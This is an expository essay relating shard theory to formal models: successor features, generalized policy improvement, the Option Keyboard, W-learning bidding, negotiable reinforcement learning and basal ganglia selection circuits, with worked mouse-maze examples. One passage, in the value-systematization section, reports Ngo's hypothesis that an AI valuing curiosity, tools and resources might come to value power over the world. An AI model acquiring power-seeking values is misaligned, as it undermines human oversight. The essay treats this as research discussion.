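The proof adds one step at a time. Let $Q_{\max}$ stand for the right-hand side. Suppose the agent takes action $a$, chooses its next action by the new rule, and then hands over to whichever stored policy is best from there. Since the new rule picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, the value of this plan satisfies

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\big] \;\ge\; r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi_i}(s', \pi_i(s'))\big] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

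for every stored policy $i$. One step under the new rule therefore never makes the agent worse off than $Q_{\max}$, and the same argument covers a second step, a third and so on. Discounting shrinks whatever comes after the handover towards nothing, so the inequality still holds when the new rule controls the agent throughout.

The proof does not use features, and Hunt and colleagues stress that the two ideas are separate. Successor features make the rule easy to apply because they give every stored policy's value for a new set of weights without further learning.

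The new policy can be better than all the old ones. Barreto and colleagues describe a commuter who knows three routes to the office. The first goes through café A, the second through café B, and the third through a park to café A and then to café B. On a day when both coffee and food matter, the commuter takes the first route to café A and then switches to the third, visiting both cafés without the detour through the park. Without the third route among the stored policies, the commuter would never go from one café to the other.

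If each estimated value may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens to

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of 0.01 in the value estimates could reduce the agent's return by as much as 0.2. This bound doesn't grow with the number of stored policies. However, taking a maximum means that policies with overestimated values are chosen more often than they should be.

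A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible one. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, then for a task with weights $w$,

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. An agent that has solved a similar task should therefore do well on a new one. As a number, the bound is very loose. For the mouse in the corridor with weights of 1 and 0.5, the nearest solved task has weights of 1 and 0, so the bound allows a loss of 10 in a maze where nothing is worth more than 1.

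With generalized policy improvement, the agent no longer stands forever where the three corridors meet. If each stored policy collects one reward and then stops, entering a corridor scores 1 and staying scores 0.9, because no policy's value includes rewards that only another policy would collect. The agent enters a corridor, repeats the comparison, and eventually collects all three rewards.

### Gates on values, and habits

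The additive model treats a shard as one thing, a gated push towards certain actions. Successor features split it into weights and stored policies. A weight that depends on context gates what the agent values, and *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) similarly interprets each weight as a preference for a feature. A stored policy is more like a habit, a way of behaving that the agent learned for an earlier purpose and can still use.

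A mouse that no longer wants cheese may still follow its old route to the cheese if that route passes through the corner. In the additive model, by contrast, an influence with a gate of zero has no effect on behaviour.

For each stored policy, the value of an action is a weighted sum over features, just as a logit in the additive model is a weighted sum over influences. Taking the maximum over policies then keeps only the largest sum for each action. Storing the same policy twice therefore makes no difference, but adding a second copy of a feature, with its own weight, would count the same cheese twice.

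Blending and choosing give different results when only a route that no stored policy would take can satisfy two goals together. Suppose that the mouse faces three one-way doors. Cheese worth 1 lies behind the left door, and the corner, also worth 1, lies behind the right. The middle door opens into a room with three exits. One exit gives 0.8 of the cheese feature, another gives 0.8 of the corner feature, and the third gives 0.6 of each. With both weights at 1 and no discounting, the values are:

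| | Left door | Middle door | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese policy | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Corner policy | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sum of separately learned Q-functions | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

Generalized policy improvement sends the mouse through one of the side doors, for a total reward of 1. The mouse could have earned 1.2 by going to the middle room and taking the shared exit. But each stored policy would take its own exit from that room, so the room's value is at most 0.8 under either policy. Summing the Q-functions leads the mouse to the shared exit, even though the sum overestimates the room's value.

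If the mouse started in the middle room, generalized policy improvement would also choose the shared exit, because a single action is enough to get there, even though neither stored policy would choose it. The rule can depart from all the stored policies at every step, but it values each action as if the mouse would follow one of those policies from then on. The rule can therefore miss a compromise that requires several departures.

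The two methods err in opposite directions. If $Q_i^*$ is the best possible value for feature $i$ alone and the weights are positive, then

$$\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^*(s,a)$$

The left side is too low when the best plan combines parts of several policies, and the right side is too high when the goals conflict.

Taking a maximum can also produce an interaction in the test of additivity when neither influence suppresses the other. Suppose a network used the highest value for each door as that door's logit. The log-odds of the middle door against the left would be −0.2 with only the cheese weight on, 0.8 with only the corner weight on, −0.2 with both and 0 with neither, so the interaction would be −0.8. It would be zero if one stored policy supplied the highest value for both doors in all four conditions. Additivity in some situations and sharp departures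 from it in others might therefore be a sign of a switch between policies.

### Experiments with changing rewards

In their first experiment, Barreto and colleagues put an agent in a simulated world of four rooms with 12 objects of three classes. Every 20,000 steps, the reward for each class changed to a random number between −1 and 1, and the agent stored a new set of successor features. Over 250 such tasks, it earned more than twice as much reward on average as an agent that reused old policies with an earlier method, and that agent earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Agents that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks also did well, and seemed to reach good performance sooner than one with exact features. All the agents received a signal when the task changed.

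In a second experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach 12 targets but practised on only four. Practice on any one target improved its performance on all the others, including the eight it never practised. The designers had used the distances to all 12 targets as features, so this transfer is less surprising than it would be if the features had left out what the unpractised tasks depended on.

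The 2020 experiment used a 10-by-10 grid containing 10 objects, each either coffee or food. Barreto and colleagues trained one policy to seek coffee and another to seek food, then gave food a negative weight. The agent immediately collected coffee while avoiding food, although it had never been trained to avoid anything. The negative weight lowered the value of any move onto a square with food, so the agent could go around the food to reach the coffee. A Q-learning agent trained only on this task started far behind but eventually did better.

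### The Option Keyboard

In these experiments the weights stayed fixed for a whole task. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) lets an agent choose new weights repeatedly during an episode. The "keys" are a few learned skills, each with its own feature to maximise, and a set of weights is a "chord". A second learner, the player, picks a chord. Generalized policy improvement then chooses the agent's actions until it selects a special action that ends the chord, and the player picks another. With $d$ skills, the keyboard needs $d^2$ value functions, because each skill needs a separate estimate of how much of each feature it would bring.

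In one test, which resembled hunger and satiety, the agent moved through a grid and picked up three kinds of food, each containing one or both of two nutrients. Its stores of both nutrients ran down over time, and each nutrient was more or less desirable depending on how much of it the agent already had. The player could give a weight of −1, 0 or 1 to each nutrient, but not 0 to both.

In one version, both nutrients became harmful above a threshold. A player that could use only the two basic skills did very badly, because both skills always collected food and kept the nutrient stores too high. Adding one chord with a negative weight helped a lot. A Q-learning agent without skills did about as well as the keyboard in this version, but did worse or learned more slowly in several others.

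In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, then had to reach a series of targets. It mostly used one of the original skills for headings close to those three, but relied on actions that came from none of them for headings in between. In the same arena, generalized policy improvement outperformed Haarnoja and colleagues' method of adding soft Q-functions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the keyboard uses forecasts of every feature for every skill, while the sum uses only each skill's forecast of its own feature.

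Barreto and colleagues describe the combinations as something between a logical "and" and a logical "or". With positive weights on two features, the agent gets some reward for either one and more for both, so the weights cannot restrict reward to cases where it gets both.

### Which policies to store

An agent could store a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every set of non-negative weights, but the number of policies in it often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, asked whether fewer policies are enough if the weights can vary from state to state.

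Their algorithm starts with one policy and trains a second network to choose the weights based on the current state and task. It then looks for tasks that the agent can't solve with any choice of weights, learns an optimal policy for one of them, and repeats. Alegre and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features, and that it never needs more policies than the coverage set contains. The proof assumes that each round of training succeeds completely.

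In a mining task with three features, two or three stored policies gave nearly optimal performance. On a simulated robot arm, the new method's lead over a method that builds the coverage set grew as the number of features rose from two to eight, even though the new method spent half its training on the weights.

For shard theory, this means an agent with graded, state-dependent gates could behave in many ways with only a few habits. In a simulated highway drive, one stored policy sped the car up for ten steps, another moved it into the right-hand lane over the next ten, and then the first took control again. During the first ten steps, the weights hardly changed, although the car kept alternating between steering, accelerating and idling. An agent's actions can therefore change quickly in response to a slow change in its values.

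State-dependent weights can also express goals that no fixed weighting can, such as collecting every item of one type before touching any of the other. The keyboard learned this task, but a deep Q-learning agent that started from scratch failed.

But Alegre and colleagues prove with a four-action example that some policies can't be produced from any set of stored policies, however the weights vary. A version for the mouse has four paths, each one step long. The cheese path gives features of (1, 0), the corner path (0, 1), a shared path (0.4, 0.4) and an empty path (0, 0). The shared path is worth 0.4 times the sum of the two weights. If that sum is positive, the larger weight is at least half of it, so the cheese or corner path is worth more. If the sum is zero or negative, the empty path is at least as good as the shared one. So no weights make the mouse strictly prefer the shared path,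 even if it needs a little of both things to survive.

A sum of logits can produce such a preference through near vetoes, as it did at the original fork, but a weighted sum of amounts has no equivalent unless one of the features measures harm.

### Where the features and weights come from

Designers usually choose the features by hand. Early option keyboards also relied on handcrafted skills, though *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes a way to discover such skills from the agent's experience. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to tasks whose reward is not an exact weighted sum of the features.

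To find this structure in a trained network, a researcher would have to identify both the features and the policies. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because some reward will fit almost any policy after the fact. In one proof, for example, Barreto and colleagues use a reward that penalises any departure from the policy. A habit of going to the corner could therefore reflect a feature for the corner, a feature for something usually found there, or only the habit itself.

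The weights usually come from outside too. In the early work, the agent either received them as a description of the task or estimated them from the rewards it observed. Barreto and colleagues compared the weights to thirst and hunger, which change how desirable water and food are, and noted that an agent could compute them directly from its observations. Weights computed this way come closest to a shard's context gate. But if the features are never all zero, unrestricted weights that vary from state to state can reproduce any reward function that depends only on the state, as Alegre and colleagues show. The weights therefore need limits, as the gates of the additive model do, to keep the model from explaining too much.

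The improvement theorem also doesn't cover weights that change during an episode, because it applies to one fixed reward. The product $\psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w(s)$ values all future outcomes by the agent's present weights, even if those weights will have changed by the time the agent reaches the cheese. If a mouse in a corridor between two targets always gives a weight of 1 to the farther target and 0 to the nearer one, it turns round every time it passes the middle and reaches neither, although either stored policy would have taken it to one. The agent could instead treat the changing weights as part of a single fixed reward, but it would then have to learn new successor features for that reward and could no longer adapt without learning.

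## Influences that judge predicted outcomes and bid for plans

Successor features forecast what a few stored policies would bring. An agent with a world model can go further and forecast the result of a plan it has never carried out. Shard theory's authors also describe shards that favour or oppose such plans. Let $o_p$ be the outcome that the world model predicts for plan $p$, and let $v_i(o_p)$ measure how strongly influence $i$, at full strength, favours that outcome. The plan's score is

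$$S(p) = \sum_i g_i(c)\, v_i(o_p)$$

and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. The letter $c$ stands for the context that sets the gates, and the verbal theory doesn't settle which context that is. It could be the agent's present situation, $s$, or the situation it is imagining, $o_p$. Baker's bids depend on the room the agent is in, which fits the present situation. The account in *broad picture of human values* fits the imagined one better. There, a shard activates because a person expects a friend to be unhappy, and someone choosing a career compares imagined futures and picks the one most popular with the shards.

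### Present gates and imagined gates

If the gates never change, the weighted sum is simply a function of the outcome. An agent with a hundred influences then chooses exactly as an agent with one fixed objective would. Less obviously, the same is true if the imagined outcome sets the gates:

$$\sum_i g_i(o)\, v_i(o) = U(o)$$

Influences switch on and off as the agent considers different plans, but each outcome gets the same score wherever the agent is. A mouse whose cheese influence activates only when it thinks of cheese could therefore behave like an ordinary maximiser of $U$.

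Gates that depend on the present situation can reverse a choice between plans. For plans A and B, let $d_i = v_i(o_A) - v_i(o_B)$. The agent prefers A when $\sum_i g_i(s)\, d_i$ is positive. If every influence favours A, the agent prefers A for any positive gate values. With two influences, if the first favours A and the second favours B, the preference flips when the ratio $g_1/g_2$ crosses $|d_2|/d_1$.

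An experimenter could tell the two readings apart by offering an agent the same two plans in different rooms, provided that the room changes neither the agent's predictions nor which plans it considers. Seeing a doughnut, for example, might change the agent's predictions by making it more confident that there is one to eat.

The equation doesn't specify which plans those are. An agent that searched every possible plan for the highest score would tend to pick one that its influences overrate. If many plans are equally good and each score contains a random, normally distributed error, the highest-scoring of five plans is overrated by 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by 3.2. Turner argues that shards steer the search for plans and that nothing in the agent searches for the plans they would rate highest. In Turner's rough pseudocode for an agent that wants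 diamonds, the agent starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five modifications at a time and adopts one that improves the predicted result. Two agents with identical gates and evaluations could then end up with different plans because they started their searches from different plans.

### The mirror and the doughnut

Baker's bids for the doughnut and thinness shards can serve as gates in an example. Eating a doughnut is worth 1 to the doughnut influence and −1 to the thinness influence, and passing it by is worth 0 to both. The agent stands beside a mirror and has to reach an exit. The short route goes through a room with a doughnut in it, and the long route avoids that room but costs 2 points of effort. Beside the mirror, the gates are 1 for doughnuts and 10 for thinness:

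| Plan | Doughnut influence | Thinness influence | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, pass the doughnut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, eat the doughnut | 1 | −10 | 0 | −9 |
| Long route | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The agent sets off on the short route, planning to pass the doughnut without eating it. In the doughnut room the gates are 10 and 1, so eating now scores 9, and the agent eats. It was right about the doughnut, the rooms and the effort, and wrong only in predicting that it would stick to its plan.

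An agent that can predict its own later gates does better by the standards it has beside the mirror. It predicts that the short route will end in eating, which it scores at −9, so it takes the long route, which it scores at −2. If the imagined situation, rather than the current one, set the gates, the agent would score eating at 9 even while beside the mirror, and it would take the short route to eat.

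The long route is still 2 points worse than walking past the doughnut, so the agent would give up as many as 2 points when beside the mirror to have someone lock the doughnut away. In *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, Baker suggested that shards might have such commitment devices and be able to see one another's plans. Baker thought this was certainly true of people, but suspected that existing reinforcement-learning agents were too simple.

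An agent can therefore avoid temptation with a simpler mechanism than a coalition of shards. A drinker who stays away from bars could have a single planner that scores outcomes with the present gates and correctly predicts what would happen once a glass was on the table. The influences can be quite crude, since all the foresight is in the world model. But that model has to include the agent's own gates, which would be hard for a network that has only learned to predict mazes.

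### Bidding the loss

So far an influence's strength has depended on the context alone, whatever the other influences favour. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed a scheme in which several Q-learners compete to control one robot, and how hard each one bids depends on what the others would do with it. Each influence has its own Q-function and proposes its favourite action, $a_i$. It also has a bid, $W_i(s)$, and the robot obeys the highest bidder. Every loser then moves its bid towards

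$$Q_i(s,a_i) - \Big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b)\Big)$$

The first term is the reward the influence expected if the robot obeyed it. The bracketed term is the reward it can expect now that the robot has obeyed another influence, where $r_i$ and $s'$ are the reward and next state that followed. An influence therefore learns to bid the amount it loses when another wins, and one that does almost as well under its rivals learns to bid almost nothing. The winner's bid is not updated, because the winner loses nothing, so an update would pull its bid towards zero and the contest would never end.

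*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) gives an example with two actions. One influence values the actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. If each bids the value of its highest-valued action, the first wins by 1.1 to 0.9, and their combined reward is 1.1. If each instead bids what it would lose under the other action, the second wins by 0.9 to 0.1, and their combined reward is 1.9.

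A plain sum of the Q-values would also choose the second action. With two influences and two actions, the two rules always agree, except in ties, because both compare the same two losses. With three influences they can disagree. Suppose one influence loses 1 if the robot turns left, and two others each lose 0.6 if it turns right. The sum selects left, because turning left loses 1 in total and turning right loses 1.2. Under W-learning the robot turns right, because the first influence makes the largest bid. Duplicating an influence can change the sum's choice but not W-learning's, which depends only on the largest bid. The robot would still turn right if ten more influences each stood to lose 0.6.

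The rules also differ over compromises. The highest bidder gets its own favourite action, so at the original fork the robot would never take the shared path, which neither influence ranks first. But the agent where three corridors meet no longer gets stuck, because each influence proposes its own corridor with a bid of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and none proposes staying put.

Humphrys compared several methods in a simulated house, where a robot had to pick up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. The scores are points per 100 steps:

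| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner for the whole task | 6.3 |
| Hand-written order of priorities | 8.6 |
| Bids learned from losses, each influence seeing only part of the state | 13.4 |
| Learned switch between five influences | 13.6 |
| Bids learned from losses, full state | 14.9 |
| Bids equal to the value of the favourite action | 15.3 |
| Losses calculated directly at each step | 18.2 |

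In the best method, Negotiated W-learning, each influence calculates at every step how much it would lose from the current leader's action, instead of learning this over time. The influence with the largest loss takes over if it outbids the leader, and the process repeats until none does. With eight influences, this took 2.3 rounds on average. Humphrys gives a reason it might beat the version in which each influence observes only part of the state. In that version, an influence that observes only smoke has to make the same bid whether or not the influence for dirt favors the same direction, so its bid is an average over quite different conflicts.

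The comparison doesn't show that bidding beats adding. Humphrys described a method that maximises the sum of the Q-values but did not test it, expecting such collective methods to dither and to let a majority override an influence facing an irreversible loss. Humphrys also used a genetic algorithm to find good reward sizes for the bidding influences, and the single Q-learner had no equivalent search. Doubling an influence's rewards doubles its bids, so the search in effect set the gates.

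W-learning requires moderately sophisticated shards. Each needs a value function, but in the original version it doesn't need to model its rivals or understand their actions. A pure reflex couldn't take part, because it has no estimate of what it loses by not firing. Experimental evidence for W-learning would be an influence that gets stronger in a fixed situation when a new rival appears, because a gate that depends only on the situation can't produce that change.

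### Shards that negotiate

David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), gives large shards far greater abilities. Udell says that a complete utility function, which ranks all possible worlds, is too big for a brain to hold. Shards are a compressed version of it, and each represents one term. The larger ones are intelligent enough to play a negotiation game and can work around small, reflex-like shards that get in their way. If shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave much as if it were maximising one blended utility function. A binge drinker who carefully avoids bars is an example of imperfect negotiation.

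Udell's other main example is a student who turns down a prestigious law school, despite the money, for fear of becoming more egotistical. The school would repeatedly reinforce the egotistical shard, so the other shards block the plan while they still can. This is a good argument against assuming that people treat their future values as fixed, but it is weaker evidence that shards negotiate. A planner that used its present gates to judge outcomes, and could predict how the school would change those gates, would also refuse, just as the agent beside the mirror took the long route.

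Negotiation matters when shards could gain from a deal. Turner has discussed an agent that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others, and whose two shards interfere with each other. Suppose its gates weight diamonds by 3 and dogs by 1 in a workshop, and the reverse in a kennel. In the workshop, the agent can gain one unit of diamonds by giving up two units of dog care. In the kennel, it can gain one unit of dog care by giving up two units of diamonds. Each trade scores 3 − 2 = 1 where the agent makes it, so the agent accepts both and ends up with one unit less of each.

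Foresight alone doesn't solve this problem. In the workshop, the agent may know that it will accept the kennel trade later whatever it does now. Under its workshop gates, accepting both trades scores −4 and accepting only the later one scores −5, so it still accepts the first. A binding agreement to refuse both would score 0 under either set of gates. An agent with fixed positive weights would never accept both trades, and one with equal weights would refuse both. This fits Udell's claim that perfect negotiation resembles a single blended objective.

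That resemblance makes successful negotiation hard to recognise from behaviour. One possible test is to close the kennel for good. An agent with fixed equal weights would still refuse the workshop trade, but one that had refused because of a deal would probably accept it, since the diamond shard would get nothing in return for holding back.

Udell also suggests that capable shards look for a common rule that satisfies each shard in the contexts where that shard is active, and compares this to people testing moral theories against their intuitions. This requirement does not determine what the rule implies in other contexts. A weighted sum, by contrast, determines a choice in every situation once its gates and evaluations are known.

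One reader of Udell's account doubted that sophisticated game theory takes place between shards in the brain, and thought that a single goal-directed shard might take over or that many might merge into one. Another objected to starting from a ranking of possible worlds. Coherence theorems constrain choices between gambles over outcomes, but do not specify whether an outcome is a state of the world, a whole history or something else.

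In a separate discussion, a commenter considered what would follow if each shard could veto plans. A plan would then have to leave every shard at least as well off as the status quo, whereas when influences are summed, a large gain for one can outweigh a loss for another. The commenter thought the veto account unlikely because it requires very intelligent shards. It can still be tested, since it implies that changing the status quo could change the agent's choice even if the available outcomes and all the gates stayed the same.

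### Weights that follow successful predictions

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) gave a precise theory of negotiation between people who share a machine. They asked what policy the machine should follow for two owners with different goals and beliefs. They required the policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other, where each owner judges by their own beliefs. If the owners share beliefs, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the machine should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, but fixed weights are not enough if their beliefs differ.

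In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. Before seeing the cake, both therefore prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

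Critch and Russell proved in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that no fixed weighting produces this policy. If the weights sum to 1, the robot gives Alice the whole cake only when her weight is at least two thirds, and gives Bob the whole cake only when her weight is at most one third, so no single weight can produce both outcomes.

The general rule, which Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had derived earlier, is that after a history $h$ the machine should choose the action that maximises

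$$\sum_j w_j\, P_j(\text{observations} \mid \text{actions})\; \mathbb{E}_j[U_j \mid h, a]$$

$P_j$ is the probability, under party $j$'s beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions, and $\mathbb{E}_j$ is an expectation under the same beliefs. In the proof, a hidden coin weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$ decides at the start which party's beliefs and utility function are the real ones. Maximising the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities is the same as acting optimally without knowing how the coin landed. As observations come in, Bayes' rule updates the probability that the coin chose each party, and those probabilities become the weights. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20.

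If the owners are replaced with influences, $w_j P_j$ acts as a gate. Unlike the context gates of shard theory, it depends on how well the influence has predicted past observations. Each observation multiplies the ratio between two gates by the ratio of the probabilities that the influences gave it, so one red cake makes the ratio 9 to 1, and a second would make it 81 to 1 if each influence gave it the same probability as the first. An agent could return to the same room with very different priorities because one influence had predicted better in the meantime. Even an observation that doesn't affect how any influence judges outcomes, like the colour of the cake, could change what the agent does. Neither effect occurs in a sum whose gates depend only on the present room. The rule also differs from a logarithmic pool, which combines what the parties would do regardless of how well they have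 predicted.

The rule requires very sophisticated shards, each with its own probabilities for the agent's observations. Udell allows for shards that have private feature detectors, and so separate pictures of the world, but also for shards that share all their detectors and draw on a single world model. In the second case, every $P_j$ is the same and the rule reduces to a plain weighted sum. Desai and colleagues also assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and the policy they have chosen for the machine. That may be reasonable for two owners negotiating a contract. But nothing in ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a network's influences towards a policy that each would endorse by its own beliefs, so the theorem is better evidence about what ideal bargainers would agree on than about what training produces.

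### How shards might become a coherent agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has objected that shard theory is not even a hypothesis because, taken literally, it mostly restates a common view of neural networks as sets of heuristics. Ngo sees a more useful version in the old idea that simple heuristics combine into subagents, which combine into larger and more goal-directed ones. In Ngo's view, advocates were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Another participant in the discussion argued that the theory begins with rules such as "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate, so it still has to explain how agents form, only now inside the head.

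Turner replied that the question had not been ignored, and pointed to an essay on training an agent to value diamonds and to a comment thread with Wei Dai about how shards might converge on a utility function. Turner also rejected the comparison with a set of heuristics because the phrase suggests a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory describes heuristics that chain together and gradually build up intelligence. But Turner conceded a substantial gap between the simple shards and the ones that negotiate. Turner had come to think that further theory was less important than checking whether real networks develop several situational shards at all, and had turned to experiments on a maze-solving network.

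According to the dogs and diamonds argument in that thread, shards that keep undermining each other leave the agent with less of everything it cares about, so an agent with enough time and the ability to modify itself would settle on a more coherent way of deciding. Turner expects many agents made of shards to end up as something like maximisers of expected utility. The argument is plausible for an agent that can already notice the pattern and change itself, but such an agent has already crossed the gap Ngo asked about. W-learning starts somewhat earlier, with separate value functions, but it still doesn't explain how a reflex acquires a value function.

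In *Value systematization*, Ngo proposes that an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarianism is the clearest human example, since it recasts many separate moral intuitions as concern for welfare. An AI that had learned to value curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value power over the world. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values, but admits that neither can yet be measured satisfactorily in a neural network, so the proposal is no more formal than the theory Ngo criticises.

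In the equation for plans, negotiation may change the gates but leaves the evaluations $v_i$ the same, whereas systematization replaces many of those evaluations with a new one that roughly agrees with them in familiar situations. The difference can matter in unfamiliar situations. If each of the old influences gives two outcomes the same score, the weighted sums for those outcomes are also equal, whatever the gates. An agent that has systematized its values might still strongly prefer one of the two.

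## Basal ganglia models of competition between actions

The basal ganglia are connected structures deep in the brains of all vertebrates. Damage to them disturbs movement without abolishing it. People with Parkinson's disease have trouble starting to move, and people with Huntington's disease make movements they can't control. Many neuroscientists explain both disorders by supposing that the basal ganglia select among candidate actions from other parts of the brain. Models of this selection start, as shard theory does, from several pressures towards different actions, which vary with the situation. Unlike shard theory, they have equations and must fit the anatomy and recorded activity of real neurons.

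### The selection problem

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, say that a selection problem arises whenever two or more systems compete for a resource they can't share. An animal's systems for feeding, drinking and escape all need the same muscles. Each action has a salience, which is how strongly its channel competes for selection. The salience of feeding depends on external cues, such as the sight of food, and on internal ones, such as low energy reserves.

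If an animal always picked the most salient action, then when it was slightly hungrier than thirsty it would eat a mouthful, become slightly thirstier than hungry, drink a mouthful, and so on, spending most of its time walking between the food and the water. Redgrave and colleagues therefore require some persistence, or hysteresis, which gives an action extra support once it is under way. They also want a system with even a slight lead to win quickly and completely, and the losing systems not to interfere with its movements.

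A network could meet these requirements without a central switch if every system inhibited every other. With $n$ systems this takes $n(n-1)$ connections, or 90 for ten systems, and an eleventh would need 20 more. A central switch needs only one connection to each system and one back, so ten systems take 20 connections and an eleventh adds two. Redgrave and colleagues argue that evolution would favour the arrangement with fewer connections for systems scattered across the brain, and that the basal ganglia are the switch. They don't claim that all selection happens there. The winner of one competition also doesn't control the whole body. People can walk and chew gum at the same time, so different groups of muscles need separate competitions, with some higher level of control to keep the winners compatible.

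### The Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave model

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned this proposal into a quantitative model in 2001. Each action has a channel, a group of neurons in each of the basal ganglia's main structures. At rest, the output neurons of every channel fire constantly and inhibit the parts of the brain that would carry out its action, so the basal ganglia block every action. In *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, Humphries and Gurney put this resting rate at about 60 spikes per second in primates. The basal ganglia select an action by silencing its output neurons, which releases that action and leaves the others blocked.

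Two signals determine which output channels fall silent. The striatum, the largest input structure, inhibits each channel more strongly as that channel's salience increases. The subthalamic nucleus excites all the channels, and does so more strongly as the salience of any competitor increases. An action is selected if the inhibition of its channel outweighs the shared excitation.

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, give the equations. Once activity has settled, and leaving out a loop through the thalamus that a later version added, they reduce to

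$$\mathrm{D1}_i = \big[(1+\lambda)\,s_i - 0.2\big] \qquad \mathrm{D2}_i = \big[(1-\lambda)\,s_i - 0.2\big]$$

$$\mathrm{STN}_i = \big[s_i - \mathrm{GP}_i + 0.25\big] \qquad \mathrm{GP}_i = \Big[0.9\sum_j \mathrm{STN}_j - \mathrm{D2}_i + 0.2\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{Out}_i = \Big[0.9\sum_j \mathrm{STN}_j - \mathrm{D1}_i - 0.3\,\mathrm{GP}_i + 0.2\Big]$$

The square brackets limit each value to between 0 and 1. $s_i$ is the salience of action $i$, and $\lambda$ is the level of dopamine, a chemical that changes how strongly striatal cells respond to their input. D1 and D2 are two kinds of striatal cell, which differ in their dopamine receptors. STN is the subthalamic nucleus and GP the globus pallidus, a structure that holds the subthalamic nucleus in check. A motor gate then multiplies the movement command of each action:

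$$e_i = \big[1 - \mathrm{Out}_i / c\big]$$

where $c$ is the output when every salience is zero. The gate is 0 if the output stays at its resting level or rises above it, and 1 if the output falls to zero.

Suppose the mouse at the fork has saliences of 0.7 for the cheese path, 0.4 for the corner path and 0.1 for the shared path, and that $\lambda$ is 0.2, the value Prescott and colleagues normally used:

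| | Cheese path | Corner path | Shared path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| D1 cells | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0 |
| D2 cells | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Subthalamic nucleus | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Globus pallidus | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Output | 0 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Motor gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The subthalamic activities add up to 0.60, so every output channel receives 0.54 of excitation. Only the cheese path gets enough inhibition from its D1 cells to cancel this, so its output falls to zero. The outputs of the other two channels rise above the resting level of 0.17, so the circuit blocks those actions more firmly than it would if the mouse had no plans to move.

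Without correction, the shared excitation would grow with every extra competitor until no action could overcome it. The subthalamic nucleus excites the globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return and so limits this growth. With one action at a salience of 0.7 and the rest at zero, the subthalamic total is 0.58. With ten actions at 0.7, it is 1.11, about twice as much instead of ten times. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II*, call this capacity scaling.

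Changing the saliences or the dopamine level changes how many actions the circuit releases:

| Saliences | Dopamine $\lambda$ | Motor gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60, 0.02, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1, 1, 0 |

In the second row, a stronger rival slows the winner down. In the third row, there is no dopamine and the mouse stays where it is. In the last row, the circuit releases two incompatible actions at once. Prescott, Gurney and Redgrave (2002, *Basal Ganglia*) describe selection under high dopamine as "promiscuous".

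Raising dopamine lets the circuit select more actions, whereas multiplying all the logits of a softmax by a larger gain, the usual way to make it more decisive, concentrates probability on the best action. A softmax also always selects an action, but the circuit can select none. For example, five actions that each have a salience of 0.7 block one another completely, and a single action with a salience of 0.2 is too weak to start.

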